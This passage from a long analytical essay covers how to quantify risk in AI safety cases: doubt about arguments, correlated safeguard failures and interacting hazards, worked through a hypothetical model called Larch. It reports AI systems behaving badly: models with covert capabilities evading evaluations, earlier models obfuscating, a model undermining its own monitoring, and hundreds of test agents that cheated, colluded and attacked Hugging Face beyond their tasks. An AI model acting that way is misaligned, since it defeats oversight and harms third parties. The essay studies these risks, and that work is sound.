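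$$0.9 \times 0.995 + 0.1 \times 0.95 \approx 0.99.$$

Multiplying doubts can also count the same prior belief twice. Suppose the developer was already 90% confident before seeing any evidence, and each argument alone would raise that to 95%. Multiplying the two 5% doubts gives 99.75% confidence, but Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives 97.6% if the two pieces of evidence are independent. The first figure is higher because much of each 95% comes from the same starting belief. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that assessors consider how much a piece of evidence changes confidence, as well as the final level.

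*The Use of Multi-Legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models an argument of this type for an idealised safety system, combining testing with formal verification, a mathematical check of the software against its specification. In one plausible example, adding the second argument cut the doubt to a third. In other cases, adding a second argument that entirely supported the claim reduced confidence in it.

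Suppose, for example, that Larch's developer runs two safety tests and scores both with the same software. Even a safe model normally sets off a few false alarms. If the second test produces none, the scoring software may be broken, in which case the good result from the first test is not evidence of safety either.

### Bayesian networks and belief functions

A Bayesian network can represent such links. The analyst draws a node for each uncertain fact and an arrow from each fact to those it influences, then supplies conditional probabilities for every node. When the analyst enters an observation, such as a passed test, software updates the probabilities of everything connected to it.

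Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which engineers write a program from a specification and also use the specification to decide which test results count as correct. If the specification is wrong, the program may be wrong and the tests may fail to show it. They report that incorrect software would pass its tests 33% of the time, or 13% if the engineers first confirmed that the specification was clear enough to test. Their published probabilities give about 14% and 8%. Changing one table entry from the stated 30% to 86% reproduces the reported results. Checking the specification is worthwhile on either set of figures, but the error more than doubles the apparent chance that incorrect software passes without that check.

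They describe the inputs as "plucked from the air" and value the network mainly for testing how one assumption affects the rest. An analyst with no data would have to invent many inputs, because a claim that depends on ten yes-or-no facts can require 1,024 conditional probabilities, one for each combination. The structure of a safety case also doesn't show which facts influence one another, so someone has to work that out separately.

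Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. An assessor might assign 70% of the available support to "Larch's monitoring works" and 10% to "it does not work", and leave 20% uncommitted. The belief in the claim is then 70%, and its plausibility, which is all the support not committed against it, is 90%. An ordinary probability of 70% would not show whether the other 30% came from bad test results or from a shortage of tests.

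Dempster's original rule for combining independent sources multiplies their support, discards combinations that contradict each other and scales up what is left to total 100%. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that this can produce absurd results when sources disagree. Suppose two reviewers investigate why Larch's monitoring missed a conversation. One gives 99% to disguised wording and 1% to a power cut, while the other gives 99% to a staff error and 1% to a power cut. The power cut is the only cause with support from both, so the rule assigns it 100%, although both thought it very unlikely.

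Other researchers have proposed many replacement rules. Bloomfield and Rushby reject the whole approach for safety cases because it uses one calculation to judge whether an argument is logical, whether it survives objections and how strong it is.

### Tests of the methods

In a review for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or something related, and one used weighted averages. Where they could, they reproduced the inventors' example and changed its inputs to see whether the answer remained sensible. They found implausible results for nine methods. The other three had no example that they could reproduce or that suited the test.

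In one method based on Bayesian networks, confidence that a system was safe depended partly on confidence that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. A reader who saw only the final figure would not have noticed that the hazard list was almost certainly incomplete.

Other methods hide a weak claim among strong ones. If nineteen claims have a confidence of 99% and one has 50%, the plain average is 96.6%, even when safety requires all twenty to be true. Averages also depend on how the developer divides the argument. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but if the developer splits the stronger claim into ten claims at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because each of the ten claims has only a tenth of the evidence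 and should therefore get less confidence than the original. Their reply depends on assessors lowering their figures when they split a claim.

The inventors had offered little evidence that their methods worked. Only two of the 12 methods had been assessed empirically. One assessment was an experiment with 31 master's students, whose answers the researchers used both to set the method's parameters and to test it. The other was a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate, but the survey did not test whether it did. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to release a critical system. Their examples show that the methods can fail, but not how often they would do so in practice.

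### When the whole argument may be wrong

Larch's total risk of 3 in 10,000 a year is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) examines this condition for estimates of very unlikely catastrophes, such as the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, destroying the Earth. The paper argues that a reported risk of one in a billion is the chance of catastrophe given that the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

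The formula that combined the chances of harm under a true and a false claim also works for Larch's total. With 5% doubt that the argument is sound, and a 1% annual risk if it is not, the total is

$$0.95 \times 0.0003 + 0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.000785,$$

or about 8 in 10,000. The possibility of a faulty argument contributes 5 of those 8. Better safeguards could reduce the 3 in 10,000 to zero on paper, and the adjusted risk would still be 5 in 10,000 unless they also reduced the doubt or the harm that would follow from a mistake. To bring the total down to 4, the developer would have to cut its doubt about the argument to about 1%.

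Buhl and colleagues' example case used a stricter limit of one in ten million a year. With the same 1% risk if the argument is wrong, Larch's developer could meet that limit only if its doubt about the argument was below 1 in 100,000. The 95% confidence that was already hard to reach in the seven-component fragment would be far too low.

The 1% risk under a faulty argument is a guess. If it were 0.1%, Larch's total would be just over 3 in 10,000, and if it were 10%, the total would be about 53 in 10,000.

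To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues consider the underlying theory, the model built from it and the calculations separately. For Larch, the theory might be that novices cannot make a pathogen without help at several steps, and the model would be the four-step pathway. They also look at error rates in published research. One analysis of biomedical journals estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinised as closely as the top ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Many such errors are harmless, so neither rate applies directly to a safety case, but they suggest that a doubt as low as 1 in 100,000 would need exceptional support.

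One objection is that an unsound argument could just as easily have overstated the risk. Ord and colleagues agree that this is possible in general, but when the claimed risk is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that some doubt always remains, so the adjustment never ends. They answer that a second, independent argument can reduce the doubt until it no longer affects the decision. If Larch's developer had another independent argument with a 10% chance of being wrong, both would be wrong only 0.5% of the time, and the total risk would fall to about 3.5 in 10,000. This assumes that the risk would still be 1% if both were wrong.

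The adjustment can also count doubt twice. If experts have already raised their estimates to allow for mistakes in the argument, the developer should not add that allowance again.

### Defeaters first, numbers second

Bloomfield and Rushby give such calculations a secondary role. In Assurance 2.0, assessors start by checking that the argument is logically valid and that the evidence is strong enough to accept each narrow claim as true. They also search for defeaters, which may contradict a claim, cast doubt on its evidence, or show that the evidence, even if accurate, does not support the claim. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it affects and every claim above that one count as unsupported, whatever the calculated confidence.

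The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. The developer must record any doubt it cannot remove and show that the risk from it is negligible. The number of individually minor doubts also needs a limit, since ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool may be tolerable when a hundred would not be. Assessors calculate confidence only after this, mainly to find weak points, compare arguments and decide where more work would help most.

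The cyber fragment illustrates the effect of the order. In it, Barrett and colleagues include a defeater based on hypothetical evidence that staff would not follow the shutdown procedure under pressure. In a purely numerical assessment, that defeater might lower one component from 99% to 90% and still leave the overall figure above the developer's threshold. Under Assurance 2.0, the developer has to disprove the defeater, change the procedure or justify accepting the doubt.

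Searching for objections can also reveal problems that no calculation would include. Barrett and colleagues describe how outside reviewers of a missile defence system discovered a risk of accidental launch. One person involved credited the reviewers' different mindset, since they were not trying to confirm that the system was safe. Practitioners also seem to prefer argument to calculation. In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners viewed numerical confidence methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

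Both numerical and verbal estimates of risk have misled decision-makers. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that managers relied on low numerical risk estimates before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, although engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways.

The main weakness of putting logic first is that acceptable doubts can accumulate. Suppose a safety case needs 100 claims to be true, and assessors accept each one at 99% confidence. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%. Without assuming independence, the doubts add up to 100%, so the sum of doubts guarantees no minimum confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby demoted the two rules partly because they give such low figures for large arguments, but a low figure may be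 correct when every claim is necessary.

Assurance 2.0 also depends on who decides that a doubt is no longer credible. The people who write a safety case usually want the system released, so Barrett and colleagues want outside challengers as well as internal ones.

Frontier AI is harder to handle because some defeaters may be impossible to resolve. A developer cannot test a model for types of cyberattack that nobody has invented, so the template relies on monitoring to catch them after release. If the developer doubts the monitoring, Assurance 2.0 requires it to assess the likelihood and severity of attacks that monitoring might miss, even though the developer cannot describe them. Applying the method strictly could block every frontier release, but if assessors accept such doubts as negligible without a good estimate, the method gives much less protection than it appears to.

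For a decision-maker with a numerical risk limit, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest putting the probability inside the main claim. Larch's developer would argue directly that the yearly risk is at most 3 in 10,000 and look for defeaters to that claim. Bloomfield and Rushby also give a formula, equivalent to Ord and colleagues', to account for the chance that the argument is wrong. The developer would still have to put a number on the doubt that remained after its search. For Larch, 1% doubt gives a total risk of 4 in 10,000, and 5% gives 8 in 10,000.

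## Checking whether safeguards fail together

Larch's total of 3 in 10,000 a year assumes that the two safeguards for each hazard fail independently, so that two failure rates of 10% give a joint failure rate of 1%. This assumption holds for the pathogen hazard only if monitoring catches people who beat refusal training as often as it catches everyone else.

A common cause is a single fact or event that makes several safeguards fail together. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Spare copies protect well against parts wearing out at random, but all copies of a design share its faults. Eckhardt and colleagues (1991), in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving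 reliability*, therefore warn against assuming that redundancy works as well for software as for hardware. Larch's refusal training and monitoring are both software, and the same company designed them.

### Opposite effects on hazards and safeguards

Positive correlation between hazards makes it less likely that at least one catastrophe happens. For Larch, the yearly chance is just under 3 in 10,000 if the three hazards are independent, but 1 in 10,000 if they always occur together.

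Positive correlation between safeguards, by contrast, raises the risk, because a catastrophe requires all of them to fail. If Larch's two safeguards always fail on the same attacks, both fail 10% of the time, instead of the 1% expected if they were independent. A developer that assumes independence for both hazards and safeguards may therefore overstate the risk up to threefold because of the hazards and understate it up to tenfold because of the safeguards.

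A safeguard that protects against several hazards can also make catastrophes from them more likely to coincide. If Larch's monitoring worked perfectly in nine years out of ten and not at all in the tenth, its average failure rate would still be 10%, and the risks from the three hazards would still add up to 3 in 10,000. But any catastrophes would happen in the years without monitoring, so the chance of two or more in the same year would be about ten times as high, though still below one in a million.

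### Four estimates from the same failure rates

Nuclear engineers often use the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed fraction of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the similar components at once. If each component fails with probability $Q$ and the shared fraction is $\beta$, the chance that two fail together is about

$$\beta Q + \big((1-\beta)Q\big)^2.$$

If $Q$ is 10% and a tenth of failures are shared, this gives 1% plus 0.81%, or about 1.8%. Engineers can estimate $\beta$ for pumps and valves from maintenance records. Larch's developer has no such records, so the figure of a tenth is only a guess.

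A common cause may also weaken safeguards without disabling them. A hidden-state model can represent this. Suppose 5% of attacks happen under conditions that the developer did not anticipate, and each safeguard fails against 90% of those. To keep the overall failure rate at 10%, each must fail against a fraction $x$ of the other attacks, where

$$0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95x = 0.1, \quad \text{so} \quad x \approx 0.058.$$

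If the safeguards fail independently within each state, the chance that both fail is

$$0.05 \times 0.9^2 + 0.95 \times 0.058^2 \approx 0.044.$$

Both safeguards fail against 4.4% of attacks, and the unanticipated 5% of attacks account for more than nine-tenths of these joint failures. In a test that included none of those unanticipated attacks, each safeguard would fail 5.8% of the time and both would fail together 0.3% of the time, about a thirteenth of the true rate.

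If the developer doesn't know whether the two safeguards' failures are related, it can say only that they fail together no more often than either one fails, so the worst case is 10%. The table compares the four estimates and adds results for five safeguards that each fail 10% of the time.

| Assumption | Two safeguards both fail | Five safeguards all fail | Larch's yearly total with two safeguards per hazard |
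|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 0.001% | 3 in 10,000 |
| Beta factor, a tenth of failures shared | 1.8% | 1.0% | 5.4 in 10,000 |
| Hidden state | 4.4% | 3.0% | 13 in 10,000 |
| Worst case | 10% | 10% | 30 in 10,000 |

If safeguards fail independently, going from two to five lowers the chance that all of them fail from 1% to 0.001%. In the hidden-state model, it lowers that chance only from 4.4% to 3.0%, because each extra safeguard stops just a tenth of the attacks in the bad state.

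A weaker safeguard may therefore reduce joint failure more than a stronger one. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness as the first two lowers joint failure from 4.4% to 3.7%. Adding instead one that fails 30% of the time in both states lowers it to 1.3%.

The 5% is also a guess. If the bad state covered 1% of attacks and each safeguard's overall failure rate stayed at 10%, both safeguards would fail together on 1.6% of attacks. If it covered 10% of attacks, they would fail together on 8.1%.

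### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification and the system acts on the majority's output. The method relies on different teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, who wrote 27 versions of a program to decide whether radar reflections came from a threat. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests.

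Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if the versions failed independently, and eight versions failed together on some inputs. A statistical test rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

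Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already offered an explanation in 1985. In their model, some inputs are harder than others. Let $\theta$ be the difficulty of an input, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on it. Two versions written separately both fail on that input with probability $\theta^2$. Averaged over all inputs, the chance of joint failure is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

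The first term is the joint failure probability if failures are independent. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Larch's hidden state is a simple case with two levels of difficulty. Its average difficulty is 0.1 and the variance is about 0.034, so the joint failure probability is 0.01 + 0.034, or 4.4% as before. Separate development is therefore not enough to make failures independent. Knight and Leveson's students worked apart, yet they pointed to similar causes when asked which parts of the task were hardest.

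In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, joint failure can be rarer than it would be if the methods failed independently. Larch's developer could aim for this by having monitoring look for signs of danger that refusal training doesn't rely on. The developer would still have to test whether this difference reduced joint failures.

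The 1986 experiment used students and one small problem, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to that problem. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately. Knight and Leveson also cite a report of common faults in about half of the redundant software systems then operating in Europe.

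A developer can check for dependence by testing both safeguards on the same attacks. Of 1,000 attempts against Larch, about 100 would get past refusal training. Monitoring would miss about 10 of those if the safeguards were independent and about 44 in the hidden-state model, a difference that is easy to detect. The check works only if the tests include the conditions that weaken both safeguards.

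Testing safeguards together also becomes impractical when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify the assumption that failures are independent at the level of reliability life-critical systems need. Showing directly that two safeguards almost never fail together would take tens of thousands of tests, which multiplying their separate failure rates was supposed to avoid.

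### Mistakes that language models share

*Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes how cheap code from language models has revived interest in N-version programming. Developers can also use language models as monitors, and might hope that models from different companies have different weaknesses.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A developer that replaces two monitors with more accurate ones may therefore gain accuracy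 but lose some diversity in the monitors' errors.

These figures describe which mistakes two models make when both are wrong, but a safety case also needs to include how often that happens. The distinction matters for monitors that only decide whether a conversation is dangerous, because two such monitors always agree when both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a more suitable measure, the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer divided by the number in which at least one is wrong. For Larch's two safeguards, this would be about 5% if they failed independently and 28% in the hidden-state model.

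*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that all 15 models it tested failed together on 1.6% of the questions. Even if each model had been wrong half the time, independent errors would have made all 15 fail together on only about 1 question in 33,000. The observed rate was more than 500 times as high. Some of the shared errors could come from flawed questions, which would affect every model.

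Using several models could still help if one correct alarm is enough to stop an attack. The best model alone was wrong on 9.5% of the questions, about six times the rate at which all 15 models were wrong on the same question. A majority vote did worse than the best model and was wrong on 15.7%. Layered safeguards are more like a system where one alarm is enough than like a majority vote, but responding to every alarm from 15 monitors would also stop many harmless conversations.

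The same problem affects forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Part of any such correlation comes from the events, since a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The figures therefore do not measure how often three AI monitors would miss the same attack, but they are a reason not to count three models as three independent experts.

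Shared errors can also distort tests of a safeguard. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked an answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. If Larch's developer used a related model to score tests of both safeguards, both failure rates could look too low for the same reason.

### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

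Developers also combine alignment techniques, which are methods meant to make a model act as its developers intend. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether these techniques would fail under the same conditions. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail.

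Three of the techniques rely on feedback from a supervisor. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and a variant uses ratings from another AI system. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. Dung and Mai judged all three vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
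- Models start pretending to be aligned early in training.
- Training on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave more widely.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over safely to new situations.

Collusion between AI systems could also defeat the two techniques that can use AI supervisors. A developer that used all three would therefore have much less protection than if the techniques failed independently.

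Other pairs overlap less, such as debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Of the seven conditions, only unsafe carry-over from training clearly defeats both techniques. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them, but they know of no leading general-purpose model trained through debate. They also recommend favouring techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable ones with common weaknesses, for the same reason that the 30% safeguard helped Larch more than another 10% safeguard did.

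Dung and Mai base the comparison on theoretical judgement and call it exploratory. Their table and text are inconsistent about one technique, iterated amplification, in which a person divides a task among weaker AI systems. They write in the text that deception and collusion might defeat it, but mark it in the table as safe from both.

The comparison also gives no probability of joint failure. Dung and Mai count a condition as a weakness if it creates a non-negligible chance of failure. To calculate the probability of joint failure, an analyst would need to know how likely the condition is (5% in Larch's hidden-state model) and how often each technique would fail under it (90%). Dung and Mai leave out monitoring, so their results do not show whether Larch's refusal training and monitoring would fail together.

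### A premise behind most of Anthropic's claims

The claims in a safety case can share a premise, much as safeguards can share a weakness. Claim 1 of Anthropic's August 2026 argument about misalignment is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to evaluate and oversee them. According to thezvi, the evidence is that the models do poorly on tests of their ability to do hidden reasoning, omit things from their written reasoning, disguise actions and misbehave selectively. He thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might also recognise the tests.

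Anthropic had used a similar premise in its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, which said it did not believe the model's deception capabilities "rise to the level of invalidating our evidence". The update also reported that earlier versions of the model had, in rare cases, engaged in active obfuscation.

In the August report, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, and that it is concerned it may have misjudged these capabilities. The table shows how four of the claims depend on Claim 1.

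| Claim | Support that depends on Claim 1 | Support that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 2: known misalignment does little expected harm | Anthropic has seen no covert misalignment | The misbehaviour it has seen mostly served the assigned task |
| 3: unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Training and tests would have revealed it | Anthropic produced it only through deliberately bad training |
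| 4: unknown context-dependent misalignment does little expected harm | Training and tests would probably have revealed it | Models may lack other abilities needed for a catastrophe |
| 5: mitigation is likely to work | Repeated attempts would lead to detection | Use outside the company is more limited |

Strong covert capabilities could also partly undermine Claim 8, on engineered misalignment, because the model might help to hide a flaw someone had built in. Anthropic's argument about people's motives would still hold.

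An analyst can estimate the total twice, once with Claim 1 true and once with it false. The calculation below starts from the invented figures used earlier for Anthropic's ratings, in which each type of misalignment contributed an expected 0.0004 catastrophes a year. The figures for a false Claim 1 are also invented. Each cell shows the expected harm before mitigation multiplied by the fraction that mitigation fails to prevent. Harm is in units of 0.0001 catastrophes a year.

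| Type of misalignment | Claim 1 true | Claim 1 false |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 20 × 1/5 = 4 | 20 × 1/2 = 10 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 10 × 2/5 = 4 | 100 × 9/10 = 90 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 20 × 1/5 = 4 | 100 × 9/10 = 90 |
| Total | 12 | 190 |

If Claim 1 has a 10% chance of being false, the overall figure is

$$0.9 \times 12 + 0.1 \times 190 \approx 30,$$

or 30 in 10,000, and nearly two-thirds of it comes from the case in which Claim 1 is false. Suppose the analyst had instead given each factor its own independent 10% chance of taking the worse value. The total would have been only about 21 in 10,000. Independent doubts rarely make misalignment more likely and mitigation weaker at the same time, but a false Claim 1 does both.

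This is the same calculation that allowed for a flaw in Larch's whole argument, except that the doubt now has a specific cause. The analyst can therefore estimate how each claim would change, instead of guessing a single risk for every way the argument might be wrong.

### A procedure for shared premises

Larch's developer can find shared premises by listing everything each safeguard needs in order to work. Refusal training and monitoring might both depend on the same definition of dangerous content, the same example conversations and the same test team. Anything on both lists is a possible common cause of failure. People who did not build the safeguards should also make lists, because the builders may take the same things for granted.

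The developer also has to check that every safeguard on its list was operating. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic described how incidents during its cyber evaluations showed that it had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment when it needed several layers of defence. Multiplying the failure rates of the planned safeguards would have counted safeguards that were not operating.

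For each shared premise, the developer estimates the chance that it is false and how often each safeguard would fail if so. It then recalculates the joint failure rate, as in the hidden-state model, and checks that each safeguard's failure rates in the ordinary state and the bad state, weighted by the probability of each state, average to its measured rate. If they don't, either an estimate is wrong or the tests did not include the bad state. If the tests left out the bad state, the developer should raise the safeguard's overall failure rate instead of lowering its ordinary-state rate to fit the test result.

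Some dependence will have causes that nobody has thought of, so the developer also needs bounds. For two safeguards with failure rates $a$ and $b$,

$$\max(0,\ a+b-1) \le P(\text{both fail}) \le \min(a,b).$$

For Larch, the chance that both fail is therefore between 0% and 10%, and the yearly total for all three hazards is between 0 and 30 in 10,000. The lower bound applies if the two safeguards never fail on the same attack, which the developer should not assume without evidence.

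Joint tests can narrow this range. If 20 of 1,000 representative and independent attacks beat both safeguards, the developer can be 95% confident that the joint failure rate is below about 3%. If tests for the other two hazards gave the same result, the upper bound on the total would fall from 30 to about 9 in 10,000. Attacks that the tests did not represent could still push the true total above that bound.

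Larch's developer can then report 3 in 10,000 under independence, 13 in 10,000 under the hidden-state model and 30 in 10,000 in the worst case, with the assumptions behind each. Larch would meet a limit of 50 in 10,000 even in the worst case and exceed a limit of 2 in 10,000 even under independence. More work on dependence could change the decision mainly when the limit is between 3 and 30 in 10,000.

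## Accounting for hazards that worsen each other

Larch's worst-case total of 30 in 10,000 a year allows for any overlap between safeguard failures, but still assumes that each safeguard fails 10% of the time. One of Larch's own hazards could raise that rate. If Larch weakened the monitoring while working inside the company, the safeguards would more often fail to stop people seeking help with a pathogen or a power-grid attack.

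### Interaction and correlation

Hazards are correlated if they tend to occur together, often because they share an outside cause. A period of international tension might lead to more attempted attacks using pathogens and more on power grids, but preventing one kind of attack would not affect the other. Hazards interact if one changes the probability or severity of another. For instance, a long power cut could close hospitals and raise the death toll from an outbreak, so preventing the power cut would also save lives in the outbreak.

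Correlation doesn't change the sum of the three risks, but interaction changes the probabilities being added. If the pathogen team calculated its estimate of 1 in 10,000 assuming that monitoring works as tested, it left out any year in which another hazard has damaged the monitoring.

A link between two catastrophes usually adds little to the total risk, because the first catastrophe is rare. Even if a power-grid catastrophe made a pathogen catastrophe a hundred times as likely, the extra risk would be 0.01 in 10,000 a year. An interaction that begins with a more common event, such as a careless change to the monitoring software, can add much more.

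### Weakened defences and combined hazards

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* uses the term "precursor" for pathways in which a model weakens a company's defences and a later model exploits the weakness. The initial weakening does no severe harm by itself, so a register that lists only catastrophes would omit it. The danger arises partly because developers use AI to build and test the systems meant to constrain AI.

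The reviewers described two kinds of precursor. A misaligned model might deliberately undermine the defences, which they rated as low to moderately plausible, but increasingly so. Or staff might give a reliable model more and more work and check less of it, until nobody understands the systems well enough to notice a fault. This requires no misalignment, and the reviewers considered it highly plausible where oversight is weak. They expected deliberate undermining to take months or years to lead to harm, but Google DeepMind's safety case covered immediate successor models for only four months.

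Misuse and misalignment can also combine, but Google DeepMind's risk categories did not allow for this. The review found that the categories also left out harm from mistakes and from interactions among many AI systems, although the company had discussed both elsewhere. Larch's developer could create the same gap by assigning misuse and misalignment to separate teams. The misuse team might assume that Larch never helps users avoid monitoring, while the misalignment team assumes that no outsider is working with Larch.

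Suppose there is a 5% chance that Larch would help such users, in which case monitoring would miss all of them. The average miss rate for monitoring would rise from 10% to 14.5%, and the pathogen risk would rise from 1 to 1.45 in 10,000. Even if each team's estimate were correct under its own assumptions, the register would omit this increase.

### A 2% chance of losing the monitoring

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that Larch's work inside the company undermines the monitoring, whether by intent or through staff's over-reliance on it. This is higher than the 1% chance of a dangerous event from the third hazard because it includes changes that would be harmless on their own. If the monitoring is undermined, the chance that both safeguards fail against the other two hazards rises from 1% to 50%. The yearly risk from each of those hazards becomes

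$$0.01 \times (0.98 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.5) = 0.000198,$$

or about 2 in 10,000, twice the original figure. With 1 in 10,000 from the third hazard, the total rises from 3 to about 5 in 10,000.

If losing the monitoring had no effect on refusal training, refusal training would still stop nine attackers in ten, and the joint failure rate would be 10%. The 50% figure is based on the assumption that monitoring also protects refusal training by letting the developer close the accounts of people who keep trying. Without monitoring, attackers can reword their questions until half of them succeed. The 50% could also be an average over different degrees of damage, such as equal chances of a 5% and a 95% joint failure rate.

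The total depends on these assumptions:

| Assumption | Yearly total, in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Nothing undermines the monitoring | 3.0 |
| 2% chance of undermining, joint failure rises to 50% for two hazards | 5.0 |
| As above, but refusal training still stops 90% of attackers | 3.4 |
| Joint failure rises to 50%, but staff repair the monitoring within a month | 3.2 |
| Joint failure rises to 50% for all three hazards | 5.9 |

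Rapid repair removes most of the added risk, so the developer has reason to test how quickly staff would notice damaged monitoring as well as how often damage occurs. The calculation assumes that the safeguards are otherwise independent. In the hidden-state model, where the safeguards already share weaknesses, the same interaction raises the total from 13 to about 15 in 10,000. This increase is similar in absolute terms to the one with independent safeguards, but much smaller as a proportion.

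### Successive models and several developers

Damage can build up if nobody repairs it. Suppose the developer releases a new version of Larch each year, and each has a 2% chance of undermining the monitoring for itself and every later version. By the fifth version, the chance that the monitoring has been undermined is

$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 0.096,$$

and the yearly total is about 12 in 10,000. A safety case that considered only what the fifth version might do would put it at 5. To include the inherited risk, the developer has to check the state of the defences before each release, using people or tools that do not depend on the earlier versions.

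Interactions between developers are harder to estimate because no developer can see all the others' safeguards. For example, an attacker might need help with two steps, where Larch blocks only the first and a rival's model blocks only the second. Each developer could show that its own model does not provide enough help for the attack, but the attacker could use the rival's model for the first step and Larch for the second.

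Comparisons with models already on the market can hide some of this risk. If Larch and a rival's equally capable model are both available, each developer could rate the risk its own model adds as low because attackers could use the other one. Adding the two estimates would leave out most of the risk from having either model available. To estimate that risk, someone would have to assess the models together.

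### Hundreds of agents in one attack

The agents in an AI system may influence one another even when they are copies of the same model. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them used a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack.

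Before the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. More than 90% of them joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of all the agents launched. If each of the 533 had independently had a 4% chance of joining, about 21 would have joined, but at least 480 did.

Shared circumstances may explain part of this difference. Many of the agents that found the board had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were already looking for ways to cheat. Most were probably copies of one model. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, identifies an internal OpenAI model as the main one involved and attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents with the same training and similar tasks might behave alike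 without any contact.

There is also evidence that the agents influenced each other directly. Hundreds switched from other projects to the attack after one posted a method that worked. According to METR, agents recognised that the attack was outside their tasks but joined because they expected it to help the group and were inclined to help their peers. Some assigned work to others, and together they reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. METR could not determine how much the coordination helped overall, because it sometimes distracted the agents or broke down into conflict.

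These agents therefore cannot count as independent trials. Suppose Larch's developer runs 1,000 copies together and none misbehaves. If the copies were independent, the $3/n$ rule would put the failure rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. If their behaviour had a correlation of only 0.1, they would count as about ten independent trials under the formula used earlier for experts with shared errors, and the upper bound would be roughly 26%. Running more copies under the same conditions would barely lower that bound.

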